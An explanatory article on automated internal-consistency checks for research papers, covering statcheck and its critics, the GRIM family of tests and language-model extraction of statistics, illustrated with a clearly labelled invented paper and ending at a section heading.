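# Automated internal-consistency checking of research papers and reports

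## What internal-consistency checks test and how they are scored

An internal-consistency check tests whether the numbers and statements in one document agree with each other. The person or program running the check uses only the document, not the underlying data. For example, a reader can spot a mismatch if the abstract of a medical paper gives 120 patients but the groups in its results table add up to 112.

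Researchers have run such checks on psychology articles, medical trials, company accounts and machine-learning papers. Automation is attractive in machine learning because there are so many papers. Submissions to ICLR, one of the field's main conferences, grew from 1,013 for 2018 to 19,619 for 2026, as Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025) note in *To Err Is Human*. AI research agents, which run experiments with little human help and write the papers on them, now add to the volume. Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond fabrication* that people often read an agent's report without seeing the code, logs and intermediate files behind it. Those readers may be able to check only the report itself.

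### Four kinds of check

The simplest check compares two statements of the same number, since documents often repeat their figures. *Document-Level Tabular Numerical Cross-Checking* (2025) gives the example of the mining company BHP, whose net assets of US$49,120 million appear in three tables of its 2024 annual report. Comparing the three values is easy, but recognising that cells in differently labelled tables refer to the same quantity is hard. The number of candidate pairs also grows quickly, and a document with 500 numbers has 124,750 of them.

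Other numbers can be calculated from the ones around them, such as a total from its parts or a percentage from two counts. A checker can redo the calculation and compare the result with the printed value. It has to allow for rounding, since a value printed as 2.0 could have been anything from 1.95 to 2.05. The program statcheck recalculates significance tests in psychology articles this way.

Sometimes the surrounding numbers can rule out some values even though they don't determine the exact one. If ten people each answer with a whole number, their average cannot be 3.47, because the ten answers add up to a whole number, and a tenth of a whole number has at most one decimal place. The GRIM test uses this reasoning to check reported averages without needing the individual answers.

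The remaining kind of check compares a figure with the text about it. *When Figures Disagree with Text* (Zhang, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) describes a 16-page manuscript with a diagram of three setups. According to the caption, the third setup takes text as input, but in the diagram an arrow runs from a photograph into it. No sentence in the manuscript states the conflict, so a reviewer has to pick that diagram out of all the figures, connect the arrow to one clause of the caption, and judge whether the two agree. Zhang and colleagues distinguish this from describing a figure, which a language model (an AI model trained to read and write text) can do fluently without comparing the figure with any claim.

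### An invented paper

The following paper is invented and will serve as a running example. Its authors want to know whether written explanations help people who label images, and they train a classifier, a program that sorts images into two classes, on the labels. These are the numbers in it:

- In the abstract, 60 annotators took part.
- In the methods section, 30 annotators worked with explanations and 28 without.
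- Annotators rated their confidence in whole numbers from 1 to 7. The mean in the group of 28 was 5.19.
- The text gives the difference between the two groups as t(56) = 2.20, p = .01.
- The classifier reached 86% accuracy on 50 positive and 150 negative images, with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.80.

The mean of 5.19 in a group of 28 comes from *The GRIM test* (Brown and Heathers, 2016), which describes a made-up study of whether drinking Kool-Aid leads people to believe that pigs can fly.

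The expression t(56) = 2.20, p = .01 contains three numbers. The 2.20 is a test statistic, which measures how far the data lie from what a statistical model predicts, in this case a model in which explanations make no difference. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* (Greenland, Senn and colleagues, 2016) defines the p-value as the probability of a test statistic at least as large as the observed one if every assumption in that model were correct. It is often misread as the probability that explanations make no difference. Researchers usually call a result statistically significant when p is 0.05 or lower. The 56 is the degrees of freedom, a number tied to the sample size that determines how unusual a given value of t is. In an ordinary comparison of two groups, it equals the number of people minus two, which is why Brown and Heathers wrote t(53) for their 55 imaginary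 students.

Sensitivity and specificity come from medical testing. Monaghan, Rahman and colleagues (2021), in *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research*, define sensitivity as the share of truly positive cases a test marks as positive, and specificity as the share of truly negative cases it marks as negative. Accuracy is the share of all cases the test gets right.

Four things in the invented paper are worth checking: whether the two group sizes in the methods add up to the headcount in the abstract, whether 28 whole-number answers can have a mean of 5.19, whether the p-value matches the test statistic and degrees of freedom, and whether the accuracy is consistent with the sensitivity, the specificity and the two image counts.

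### What the checks leave out

Checking citations is separate from checking internal consistency because it requires other documents. *sciwrite-lint* (Samsonau, 2026) presents a program with a separate part for each job. One part checks whether cited papers exist and support the claims attached to them, and the other compares text with tables, abstract with body, and captions with figures. Language-model checkers tend to mix internal checks with checks against outside information. Bianchi and colleagues' checker flagged a 2018 conference paper for describing a dataset as 30 million pairs when the real size was about 0.3 million. The checker had no search tool, so they concluded that the true size must have come from the model's training. The flag was correct, but it resulted from a fact check against outside knowledge.

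Rerunning a study also requires more than the document. *An Audit of Machine Learning Experiments on Software Defect Prediction* (Destefanis, Yousefi and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes reproducibility, which means recreating a study's results with the same data and procedure, from replicability, which means getting consistent results across different studies. Reproducing a result can expose a bug in the code that a consistency check would usually miss, because a buggy program can still produce numbers that agree with each other.

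Passing a consistency check does not show that a claim is true. Greenland and colleagues stress that a p-value assumes, among other things, that the researchers did not use their intermediate results to decide which analyses to present. If they did, the p-value may be badly misleading even though a recalculation will match it.

If all its numbers agreed, the invented paper would pass every check described above, even if no annotator had ever rated anything and the data were made up. Alfaqeeh and colleagues make the same point about papers by AI agents, noting that consistency checks test whether numbers cohere but not whether the experiment in question produced them. Agreement can even be grounds for suspicion. Brown and Heathers observe that when a mean is impossible but the printed test statistic and p-value follow from it exactly, someone may have typed invented means into an online calculator.

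A failed check shows little more than that something is wrong with the reporting. The cause could be a typing error or deliberate manipulation. When a p-value doesn't match its test statistic, it is often impossible to tell without the raw data which reported number is wrong, according to Nuijten, Hartgerink and colleagues (2015) in *The prevalence of statistical reporting errors in psychology (1985–2013)*.

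### From manual audits to language models

People first did these checks by hand. *Accuracy of data in abstracts of published research articles* (1999) covered 44 articles from each of six medical journals and found that between 18% and 68% of abstracts, depending on the journal, contained data that disagreed with the body of the article or did not appear there. *A scoping review of comparisons between abstracts and full reports* (Li, Abbade and colleagues, 2017) collected 17 such studies and found a median inconsistency of 39%, although 11 of the 17 compared conference abstracts with papers published later, when the study itself may have changed. *Believability of relative risks and odds ratios in abstracts*, another manual audit, recalculated 27 trial results with p-values close to 0.05 and found four of the 23 significant ones wrong and five more doubtful. *(Errors in statistical tests)3*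 reports that a widely read 2004 audit of p-values in medical papers used a faulty statistical model in its own analysis of last digits. Software with fixed rules later automated the arithmetic. DConfusion, a tool for classifier scores, appeared in 2014, followed by statcheck in 2015 and GRIM in 2016. *The Prevalence of Errors in Machine Learning Experiments* (Shepperd, Guo and colleagues, 2019) based its examination of 49 papers on DConfusion. In *An overview of tools for detecting irregularities in reported summary statistics*, Jung, Hussey and Elson describe a growing number of such programs. They expect more demand for them because Cochrane, an organisation that publishes systematic reviews of health research, plans to require a set of checks named INSPECT-SR in all its reviews. Language models made it possible to run checks that need no fixed format. Bianchi and colleagues ran theirs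 on 2,500 machine-learning papers in 2025, and *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues, 2026) compared twelve AI reviewing systems.

### Precision, recall and rare errors

A program that reads thousands of papers will raise thousands of flags, each a possible error that nobody has confirmed yet. Precision and recall measure how well the program performs. Precision is the share of flags that are real errors. Recall, or the detection rate, is the share of real errors that the program flags. In medical terms, recall is "sensitivity", and Monaghan and colleagues use "positive predictive value" for precision.

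Precision is easier to measure than recall because people can check each flag. Bianchi and colleagues checked 316 flags and confirmed 263, a precision of 83%. Measuring recall requires knowing every error in a paper, which nobody does for a real paper. They therefore inserted 90 errors into copies of five of their own papers, and the checker found 60% of the inserted errors.

Mistakes of that sort are called injected errors. Other tests use documented errors, which arose in a real paper and were recorded by a reviewer, a correction or a retraction. Zhang and colleagues used documented errors in their study of figures. Injected errors are easy to count, but they may not resemble the mistakes authors make, as Zubeldia and colleagues concede about their own. They injected errors at three levels of severity. Among numerical errors, the mildest included a change in the second decimal place between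 abstract and body, and the most blatant included percentages that add up to more than 100. Recall is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which kinds of error the checker had to find.

Some statements also cannot be checked. Shepperd and colleagues could not test 29% of the 2,456 results in their sample because the papers reported too few numbers. A paper that gets no flags may therefore be consistent, or it may contain nothing the checker could test.

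False alarms have to be measured separately. Zubeldia and colleagues gave each system a copy of every paper with no injected errors. A flag on one of these copies could still be correct, because the original paper may contain mistakes, so a further round of judging determined which flags were false.

How much false alarms matter depends on how rare errors are. Take a checker that reads 1,000 statements, of which 20 are wrong. It has a recall of 80%, so it flags 16 of the 20. It also raises a false alarm on 2% of the correct statements, which sounds low, but there are 980 of those, and 2% of 980 is about 20. The user gets about 36 flags, of which 16 are real, for a precision of roughly 45%. In general,

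$$\text{precision} = \frac{r\,e}{r\,e + f\,(1-e)}$$

where *r* is recall, *e* is the share of statements that are wrong and *f* is the share of correct statements that set off a false alarm. The same checker gives very different precision on different material:

| Wrong statements in 1,000 | Real errors flagged | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 160 | 16 | 91% |
| 20 | 16 | about 20 | 45% |
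| 5 | 4 | about 20 | 17% |

Better recall barely improves precision here. With 20 wrong statements, a checker that caught all of them would have a precision of only about 51%. Cutting the false-alarm rate from 2% to 0.2%, with recall left at 80%, would raise precision to 89%.

For the same reason, a precision figure from one set of papers may not hold for another. Bianchi and colleagues drew their 316 flags from 60 papers in which the checker had already marked at least one potentially substantive mistake. These papers probably contain more errors than most, so precision across all papers could well be lower than 83%.

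## Recomputing p-values with statcheck

A reader can check the line t(56) = 2.20, p = .01 in the invented paper without using the rest of the paper, because the first two numbers determine the third. statcheck does this for every such line it can find in an article. Michèle Nuijten of Tilburg University and Sacha Epskamp wrote it as a free package for the statistics language R. Authors can also upload a manuscript to a web version.

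### How the program works

statcheck first converts a PDF or web page to plain text. Some journals print signs such as "<" or "=" as small images, which disappear in the conversion, and the line then no longer looks like a test result. Web pages convert more reliably than PDFs.

The program then searches the text for fixed patterns of characters. The patterns follow American Psychological Association (APA) style, which prescribes the name of the statistic, the degrees of freedom in round brackets, the value, a comma and the p-value. According to its manual, statcheck recognises correlations and t, F, χ², Z and Q tests written this way. It is therefore suited mainly to psychology papers. In a pilot study, Nuijten and colleagues found few journals in other social sciences that use APA style.

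For each match, statcheck calculates p from the test statistic and degrees of freedom. By default it assumes a two-sided test, which counts a difference in either direction as evidence. It then compares the calculated p with the printed one, allowing for rounding in both, and labels the result consistent or inconsistent. If the recalculation also moves an inconsistent result across the 0.05 threshold, statcheck labels it a "decision error", called a "gross inconsistency" in early statcheck papers.

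One-sided tests need an exception. A researcher who predicts the direction of a difference in advance may count only differences in that direction, which halves the p-value if the prediction is correct. *Using AI-Powered Data Extraction to Improve Reproducibility in Scientific Literature* (Pleunes, 2025), a bachelor's thesis at Leiden University, gives the example t(18) = 2.09, p < .05. The two-sided p is just above .05 even at the largest t that rounds to 2.09, while the one-sided p is about .025. If the user switches on the correction for one-sided tests, statcheck searches the whole article for "one-tailed", "one-sided" or "directional". It accepts the result if it finds one of these words and the result would be correct as a one-sided test.

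This rule is crude because the word may refer to a different test in the same article. It also fails when the effect went against the prediction. The correct one-sided p is then 1 − p/2, which statcheck will wrongly flag, according to its manual.

### Three results worked through

A t reported as 2.20 could have been rounded from any value between 2.195 and 2.205. With 56 degrees of freedom, those limits give two-sided p-values of .0323 and .0316. A p reported as .01 could have been rounded from any value between .005 and .015. The two p-value ranges don't overlap, so statcheck flags the result. The inconsistency is an ordinary one because .032 and .01 are both below .05, so the difference between the annotators remains significant.

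If the paper had declared a one-sided test because it predicted that explanations would raise confidence, the p-value would be half as large. That is about .016, which rounds to .02, so the result would still be flagged.

A t of 2.20 can't give a two-sided p below .028 at any sample size, so the discrepancy over whether there were 58 or 60 annotators can't explain the mismatch. If the test was two-sided, either the t or the p is wrong. A t of about 2.67 would have produced the printed .01.

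*statcheck a spellchecker for statistics* (Nuijten, 2018) gives "t(58) = 1.91, p < .05" as an example of a decision error. The recalculated p is .06, so the result was reported as significant but is not.

Rounding lets some similar cases through. Nuijten and colleagues give the example of t(28) = 2.0, p < .05. A t of exactly 2.0 gives p = .055, but a t of 2.05 can be rounded down to 2.0 and gives p = .0498, so statcheck accepts the result. The fewer decimals authors report, the more results the program has to accept. It also accepts t(99) = 1.95, p = .05, because the recalculated value of .054 rounds to .05. An author who calls that result significant is still wrong.

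### The audit of eight psychology journals

Nuijten and colleagues ran statcheck on 30,717 articles published in eight psychology journals between 1985 and 2013. It extracted 258,105 test results, of which 9.7% were inconsistent and 1.4% were decision errors. Because an article typically contains many tests, the shares of articles affected were much higher, with 49.6% containing at least one inconsistency and 12.9% at least one decision error.

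Those last two percentages are shares of the 16,695 articles in which statcheck found at least one result it could read. The other 14,022 articles either contained no significance tests or reported them only in tables or other formats statcheck couldn't read. The proportion left out ranged from 15% of articles in the *Journal of Personality and Social Psychology* to 76% in the journals of the Public Library of Science. Of all the articles downloaded, 27% had a detected inconsistency and 7% had a detected decision error. These are low estimates for the literature as a whole, since nobody checked the unread results.

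The number of tests per article also affects the comparison between journals. The *Journal of Personality and Social Psychology* had one of the lowest error rates per p-value, but the highest share of articles with an inconsistency (57.6%), because its articles contained more p-values (a median of 19).

Nuijten and colleagues found no increase in the rate of reporting errors, although some earlier work had suggested one. In the five journals with data for the whole period, the average share of inconsistent p-values per article stayed level or fell, and so did the share of decision errors. In two of these journals, the share of articles with at least one inconsistency rose because the average number of tests per article grew from 10–15 to around 30.

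Decision errors were more common among p-values reported as significant (1.56%) than among those reported as nonsignificant (0.97%). Recalculation lowered the share of significant results from 76.6% to 74.4%. Deliberate rounding down could produce this pattern, and about a fifth of psychologists in an earlier survey admitted to it. But authors may also double-check disappointing results more carefully than welcome ones, or journals may prefer papers in which an accidental error happened to produce significance. The audit's data are consistent with all three explanations. The two groups are also not quite comparable, since a p of .06 is easier to misreport as significant than a p of .78. Most inconsistencies did not affect significance, which suggests that most were accidents.

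Manual checks support the audit's overall findings. Nuijten and colleagues list seven earlier studies, mostly in psychology, that found between 4.3% and 14.3% of results inconsistent. They also ran statcheck on the 49 articles from one of these studies, which Wicherts, Bakker and Molenaar had coded by hand in 2011. The human coders found 4.3% of results inconsistent, and statcheck found 7.2%. For decision errors, the figures were 0.9% and 1.0%. The audit's estimate that one in eight articles contains a decision error is therefore probably more reliable than its estimate that half contain at least one inconsistency.

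Part of the gap arose because statcheck counts p = .000 as an error and the human coders did not. A p-value can't be exactly zero. Most of the rest came from corrected p-values, which became the main subject of a dispute about the program.

### Which results statcheck can read

In that comparison, statcheck read 67.5% of the results the coders had extracted. Most of those it missed fell into two groups. In 201 cases, another number appeared between the test statistic and the p-value, as in F(2, 70) = 4.48, MSE = 6.61, p < .02. Another 150 were in tables, where the degrees of freedom are often in a caption or column heading, so no single line contains the whole result.

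The developers then made a second, more detailed comparison in *The validity of the tool "statcheck" in discovering statistical reporting inconsistencies* (2017). They dropped one article that had since been retracted, which left 48 articles and 1,120 results. Pleunes reports that statcheck detected 685 of these results, or 61%. The developers and the program's website also give this figure.

Coverage can be far lower for other kinds of papers. Nuijten and Polanin (2020) ran statcheck on 402 meta-analyses, studies that pool the results of earlier studies. Only 87 contained any test result in APA style in their main text. Statcheck would also miss most of the results in a machine-learning paper that reports them in tables.

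The harshest criticism of the pattern matching is Böschen (2024), in *statcheck is flawed by design and no valid spell checker*. Böschen, a psychologist at the University of Hamburg, wrote 187 short test results and gave them to statcheck. It handled standard APA results correctly but overlooked many small variations:

- a semicolon instead of a comma, as in t(12)=1.2; p=.34
- square brackets around the degrees of freedom
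- an effect size between the statistic and the p-value
- a comma inside a large number, as in t(1,234)=5.6
- a χ² with a properly raised 2

Böschen also found that statcheck could mistake other statistics for χ². He made up a result for each letter of the alphabet, in capitals and lower case, in the form A(12)=.3, p<.05. statcheck detected 46 of the 52 and treated 43 of them as χ² tests. Most of these letters would never appear as a test statistic in a real paper, but authors do sometimes report R², a measure of how well a model fits, with a p-value. statcheck read R²(12)=.3, p<.05 as a χ² test, calculated a p close to 1 and wrongly reported a decision error.

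Böschen's most important point concerns typing errors. Unlike a spellchecker, statcheck ignores strings it doesn't recognise. When he typed "t(12)=1..2" or gave a correlation of 1.2, which is impossible, the program returned nothing. The typing errors an author would want to catch can therefore keep a result from being checked. A journal that requires a clean statcheck report may also accept papers whose results the program never checked. The package does list every result it extracts, along with a rough estimate of how many p-values lay outside a complete APA result, so a careful user can notice the gaps.

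Böschen concludes that nobody should use statcheck, even on a single manuscript, but his evidence doesn't support so broad a conclusion. He made up the strings, so they show which formats fail but not how often those formats occur. For psychology articles, the 61% from real papers is the better guide. Böschen also declares that he wrote a competing extraction program, JATSdecoder, which picked up all 187 strings.

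Since then the developers have fixed some of these faults. *Extract Statistics from Articles and Recompute P-Values* (Nuijten and Epskamp, 2026) lists version 1.6.1, released on 26 October 2026, as the latest. According to the release notes (statcheck, 2026), a new PDF converter recognises oddly typeset signs and reads two-column pages in the right order, and the program is better at reading χ² tests, including the Greek letter and the raised 2. The program still finds APA-style results by pattern matching, so an effect size in the wrong place will probably still make it miss a result. The accuracy figures on the website come from the 2017 study, which tested version 1.2.2.

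### Whether its flags are right

Thomas Schmidt objected in *Sources of false positives and false negatives in the STATCHECK algorithm* (2016) that statcheck cannot handle corrected p-values.

Researchers correct p-values for good reasons. Someone who runs three tests has three chances of a fluke, and the Bonferroni correction compensates by demanding stronger evidence from each. One way to apply it is to divide the threshold by three, so that a p-value has to be below .0167 instead of .05. The other is to keep the threshold and multiply each p-value by three, so that .01 becomes .03. The second method leads to the same decision, but the printed p no longer matches the printed test statistic, and statcheck flags it. (A Bonferroni correction can't excuse the invented paper, because it makes p larger and the printed .01 is too small.)

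Experiments that measure the same people under several conditions cause a similar problem. The usual F test for such data assumes sphericity, which means that the differences between conditions have the same variance for every pair of conditions. When the data violate this assumption, the Greenhouse-Geisser and Huynh-Feldt corrections reduce the degrees of freedom, which raises p. Authors often report the corrected p with the original degrees of freedom, so the two don't match.

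The argument became heated because statcheck reports on thousands of papers had appeared on the discussion site PubPeer. The German Psychological Society took up Schmidt's point in a letter, DGP (2016), and demanded the immediate removal of any post that proved to be a false alarm. The developers answered in *Statcheck response* (2016) that they had compared the program with manual checks and stated its shortcomings in their publications.

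The 2015 article had played down corrections because only 96 of the 30,717 articles contained the word "Bonferroni" and nine contained "Huynh-Feldt". The 2017 study acknowledged that corrections were more common than this, by a factor of about 50 according to Schmidt. It also found that 97 of the 798 inconsistencies in the selected articles (12%) were associated with a correction, according to Pleunes, who reprints the counts. So corrections cannot explain the high error rates in the audit. The share was much higher for the Greenhouse-Geisser correction, at 66 of 198. A researcher whose experiments mostly need this correction has reason to distrust statcheck's flags even if the audit is broadly right.

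Researchers also disagree about what counts as an error. Nuijten and Polanin regard it as an inconsistency when a p-value has been multiplied to correct for multiple tests but appears next to an uncorrected test statistic. They advise authors to lower the significance threshold instead. The printed numbers don't match, but the author may have done the statistics correctly, and a public flag looks like an accusation.

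The choice of definition greatly changes the results of the 2017 study. The narrow definition in the table below follows the human coders. The broad definition adds 18 results that the coders had accepted: seven with p = .000 and 11 with a Huynh-Feldt correction but uncorrected degrees of freedom. Precision is calculated from Pleunes's counts.

| Definition of an error | One-sided correction | Errors flagged | False alarms | Errors missed | Accuracy | Precision |
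|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | off | 34 | 26 | 0 | 96.2% | 57% |
| Narrow | on | 29 | 19 | 5 | 96.5% | 60% |
| Broad | off | 52 | 8 | 0 | 98.8% | 87% |
| Broad | on | 47 | 1 | 5 | 99.1% | 98% |
| Decision errors only | off | 8 | 6 | 0 | 99.1% | 57% |
| Decision errors only | on | 7 | 0 | 1 | 99.9% | 100% |

The study originally printed 5 where the table has a single false alarm. Pleunes noticed the error when he recalculated the percentages, and the developers corrected it.

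The developers summarise these results as an accuracy of 96.2% to 99.9%. Accuracy here is the share of the 685 detected results that statcheck classified correctly, and it hardly changes from row to row while precision ranges from 57% to 100%. Schmidt explained in a reply beneath Nuijten's 2018 article that this is because most results are consistent, so a program that approved everything would also score about 95%. He therefore preferred to report that 60% of statcheck's flags were correct and that it found only 52% of all the errors, assuming the results it never detected contained errors at the same rate as the others.

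Schmidt's 60% depends on the narrow definition and rises to 98% under the broad one. His 52% rises only to about 55%, because statcheck can't flag an error in a result it hasn't read. These figures suggest that false alarms are a minor problem for a user who checks each flag by hand, but that a clean report is little evidence about the results statcheck can't read. Schmidt advised checking every test by hand and running statcheck afterwards.

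All of these figures come from 48 articles in two journals, and the decision-error rows are based on eight errors. The human coders also included only results reported as significant, so the study does not measure how well statcheck finds significant results misreported as nonsignificant.

### Language models as readers

Most of statcheck's misses occur because it fails to extract results correctly from the text. Its calculations are reliable once it has the right numbers. Pleunes therefore used a language model to extract the results and ordinary code to do the calculations. His script splits an article into overlapping pieces of 500 words. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini lists the test results in each piece, including whether a test was one-sided or used a sphericity correction. The code then calculates the range of possible p-values, as statcheck does. Pleunes ran each article three times and kept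 the most frequent output, at a cost of about two cents per article.

Pleunes tested the script on 40 of the 48 articles from the validity study. It found 805 of 869 hand-coded results, or 93%. Most of the 64 misses were faults in the hand coding, including 45 results that no program could have checked because they had no printed p-value. Without the entries that didn't belong in the file, the detection rate was 98.4%. The script also found five valid results that the human coders had overlooked, and he located each one in its article to confirm that the model had not invented it.

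Pleunes acknowledges that the comparison with statcheck's 61% is unfair. He had left out eight articles because their tables were missing from the web versions, and tables are one of statcheck's main weaknesses. Even if the script had found nothing in those eight, it would have detected 805 of the full 1,120 results, or 72%. The faulty hand coding also lowered statcheck's own detection rate, which would rise to about 64% if the 45 results without a p-value were removed.

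The script's flags were fairly reliable. Under the narrow definition, 53 of 64 were correct (83% precision), and it missed one error. Counting p = .000 as an error raised precision to 94%. Three of the four remaining false alarms occurred because the model read "<" as ">". When statcheck's strict patterns fail, they usually skip a result, whereas a language model can also return a wrong number or sign that looks like a normal extraction. Someone therefore has to compare each flag with the original page, but this won't catch misreadings that happen to produce a consistent result.

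GPT-4o-mini was a small model even in 2025, so newer ones may well read more accurately. Among the harder cases, the study did not test results in tables, correlations or Z tests, and it tested only a handful of corrected p-values.

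## Testing whether reported means and model scores are possible

Many papers report only a mean and a sample size, which leaves statcheck nothing to recalculate. If the data are whole numbers, such as ratings from 1 to 7, these two numbers can be enough to show that something is wrong. The same reasoning applies to a classifier's accuracy, because the number of correct answers is also a whole number.

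### The GRIM test

GRIM stands for "granularity-related inconsistency of means". The total *S* of *n* whole-number ratings is also a whole number, and their mean is *S*/*n*, so possible means are 1/*n* apart. For the 28 annotators in the invented paper, the gap is about 0.036.

No whole-number total divided by 28 rounds to the printed mean of 5.19. A total of 145 gives 5.179, which rounds to 5.18, and the next total, 146, gives 5.214, which rounds to 5.21.

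A program can reach the same answer by working backwards from the mean. A value printed as 5.19 could have been anything from 5.185 to 5.195 before rounding. Multiplying both limits by 28 gives totals from 145.18 to 145.46, and there is no whole number in that range. In general, a mean *M* printed to *D* decimal places is possible only if some whole number *S* satisfies

$$n\,(M - 0.5 \times 10^{-D}) \;\le\; S \;\le\; n\,(M + 0.5 \times 10^{-D})$$

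For *n* people and a mean reported to *D* decimals, the range of allowed totals is *n* × 10<sup>−*D*</sup> wide. With 28 people and two decimals the width is 0.28, so about 28% of all two-decimal means are possible, and a mean with random decimals would fail 72% of the time. With 50 people it would fail half the time. At 100 people the range is 1 wide and always contains a whole number, so every two-decimal mean passes, whether or not it is correct. Means with one decimal reach this point at 10 people, and means with three decimals at 1,000.

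If each person answers *k* questions and the paper reports the average over all of them, the steps between possible means shrink from 1/*n* to 1/(*nk*), as they would with a sample *k* times as large. If the 28 annotators had each answered three questions about their confidence, there would be 84 ratings, and a total of 436 would give a mean of 5.19. With two questions each, 5.19 would still be impossible.

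The sample size matters just as much. A mean of 5.19 is possible for 27 people (140/27 = 5.185), so a single annotator who skipped the question would explain the failure. The two extra people in the invented paper's abstract would not explain it, because adding both to this group makes 30, for which the nearest possible means are 5.17 and 5.20.

### What GRIM found, and where it goes wrong

Brown and Heathers started with 260 recent articles from leading psychology journals and could test 71 of them. They found at least one impossible mean in 36 of the 71, and several in 16. They requested the data behind 21 articles and received nine datasets, each of which confirmed at least one reporting error. Some of the articles needed extensive corrections. This is good evidence that GRIM finds real errors, but the other 12 requests produced no data, and authors who share data may differ from those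 who don't. The finding that half of the articles had an impossible mean also applies only to testable articles, which have small samples and whole-number data.

Other researchers now use GRIM to screen studies before pooling them. *Sinomenine ameliorates rheumatoid arthritis in rodent models*, a meta-analysis of animal experiments, applied it to 11 studies that reported whole-number scores and found potential inconsistencies in seven. Excluding those seven did not materially change the pooled results.

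*Tools of the data detective*, a review of methods for finding anomalies in psychology data, attributes most impossible means to carelessness and only rare ones to dishonesty. Sometimes a mean flagged as impossible is correct, and the person running the test has misunderstood how it was calculated.

*Assumptions, Borderline Cases, and Misapplications of the GRIM Test in Forensic Metascience* (2026) recounts a dispute over experiments by Wisman and Shrira, who reported that men can process the smell of women's sexual arousal. A critic, Sakaluk, applied GRIM-style checks as if each man had given one attractiveness rating per smell, and found several impossible means. Wisman and Shrira replied that each score combined two or three ratings, such as pleasantness and sexiness. Combining ratings allows scores to vary in finer steps, so some of the means that had failed the check were possible.

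The commentary describes several other ways GRIM can raise a false alarm. Age looks like a whole number, but researchers sometimes calculate it from dates of birth, and then GRIM doesn't apply. A printed mean of "3.4" may also be ambiguous, because it could be rounded to one decimal place or be 3.40 with the zero dropped. With 16 people, 3.4 is possible but 3.40 is not.

Researchers disagree about how to round exact halves. The commentary discusses a trial with 40 cancer patients in each group that reported means of 5.67 and 5.77 on a whole-number scale. The nearest totals, 227 and 231, give exactly 5.675 and 5.775. Ordinary rounding turns these into 5.68 and 5.78, so the commentary counts both reported means as failures, though borderline ones. *Statistical heartburn*, which tested four articles about pizza from a Cornell University laboratory, more cautiously allowed halves to round up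 or down, and both of the trial's means would pass under that rule. The journal later retracted the trial after concerns about its data and p-values, but these two means alone would have been weak evidence against it.

### Standard deviations, yes/no data and reconstructed datasets

A standard deviation (SD) measures how widely values spread around their mean. Whole-number data also limit which SDs are possible. Jordan Anaya's GRIMMER test, from 2016, checks whether a mean and SD can occur together in such data. Lukas Jung's free R package *scrutiny* includes a later version of the test by Aurélien Allard.

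The test uses the sum of the squared values, *Q*, which follows from the total, the SD and the sample size:

$$Q = (n-1)\,\mathrm{SD}^2 + \frac{S^2}{n}$$

*Q* must be a whole number because the square of a whole number is whole. It must also be odd when the total is odd and even when the total is even, because a whole number and its square are either both odd or both even.

scrutiny's *GRIMMER basics*, a guide to the function, works through a mean of 2.6 and an SD of 2.05 for 25 people. The mean alone passes GRIM, with possible totals of 64, 65 and 66. For a total of 65, the rounding range of the SD puts *Q* between 269.37 and 270.35, so *Q* would have to be 270. That is even, while 65 is odd. The other two totals fail in the same way, so no 25 whole numbers have this mean and this SD.

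GRIMMER raises the same false alarms as GRIM. The guide includes six results from a three-question scale, and GRIMMER wrongly flags three of them if the user treats the scale as a single question. The test also depends on the formula used for the SD. Most statistics programs divide by *n* − 1, but NumPy, a widely used Python library, divides by *n* by default. Machine-learning researchers often work in Python, so a checker that assumes the usual formula could flag a correct SD in their papers.

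For yes/no data coded as 1 and 0, the mean is simply the share of ones, and it determines the SD:

$$\mathrm{SD} = \sqrt{\frac{n}{n-1}\,m\,(1-m)}$$

DEBIT (descriptive binary test) compares the printed SD of yes/no data with the SD calculated from the mean and sample size. scrutiny's *DEBIT* gives the example of 20 people with a mean of 0.35 and an SD of 0.18. The calculated SD is 0.49, so the result fails. DEBIT works at any sample size, but few papers print an SD for yes/no data.

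SPRITE reconstructs datasets that could have produced a reported mean and SD. It starts with made-up answers that have the right mean, then changes individual values while keeping the mean fixed, until the SD also matches. Repeated runs can produce many datasets that fit the same summary. *rsprite2*, an R package that automates the method, also handles scales with several questions and lets the user limit how often a particular answer may occur.

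SPRITE is useful when numbers are possible but odd. Suppose the 28 annotators had a mean confidence of 6.50 on the scale from 1 to 7, with an SD of 1.50. Both values pass GRIM and GRIMMER, but only one set of answers fits them, in which 25 people chose 7, two chose 3, one chose 1 and nobody chose 4, 5 or 6. Someone who knows the field would have to judge whether that is believable, given the question and the people. Usually many datasets fit, and a reader can look for features they all share.

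### What a person still has to supply

Software automates the arithmetic of all these tests. Jung's scrutiny package can test a whole table of results at once and show step by step why any of them fail. It has functions for restoring dropped zeros, comparing percentages with counts and checking whether group sizes add up to a stated total, which would catch the mismatch between 58 and 60 annotators. If a paper gives only the total number of participants, the package can also try different ways of dividing them into groups.

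The user still has to enter the right information. For GRIMMER, this is the mean, the SD, the sample size, the number of decimals, the number of questions behind each score and the type of data. The last two are compulsory in scrutiny, so the user at least has to look them up before reporting an error.

Extracting these inputs is harder than extracting a test result for statcheck, because they are rarely in one place. The mean may be in a table, the sample size in the methods section and the number of questions in an appendix. The number of people who answered a particular question may not be in the paper at all. Pleunes noted that GRIM lacked automation and wrote a second script that uses a language model to extract the data for the test. A language model can probably find the sample size if the paper reports it, but not otherwise.

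### Possible values of a classifier's accuracy

On a test set of 200 images, accuracy can change only in steps of 0.5 percentage points. The 86% in the invented paper is possible because it corresponds to 172 correct images, but 86.3% would be impossible for a single run.

Averaging makes the steps between possible scores smaller. Researchers often train a model several times and report the mean accuracy. Five runs on the same 200 images produce 1,000 answers, so the mean moves in steps of 0.1 points and 86.3% becomes possible. Cross-validation, another common method, divides the data into parts called folds and tests on each fold after training on the others. With five folds of 40 images, accuracy within a fold moves in steps of 2.5 points, but the average over the folds moves in steps of 0.5.

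With 1,000 or more answers, this check can't rule out any percentage reported to one decimal, so it is little use for large test sets. Checking the relations between several scores is more informative because it doesn't depend only on the gaps between possible scores.

Accuracy is an average of sensitivity and specificity, weighted by the number of positive and negative images. In the invented paper, a sensitivity of 0.90 means that the classifier got 45 of the 50 positive images right, and a specificity of 0.80 means 120 of the 150 negative ones. The accuracy should be

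$$\frac{0.90 \times 50 + 0.80 \times 150}{200} = \frac{165}{200} = 82.5\%$$

and not 86%. A reader who looked only at the three scores would probably miss this, since 86% lies between 80% and 90%, as a weighted average should. The two image counts reveal the problem.

### How mlscorecheck tests several scores together

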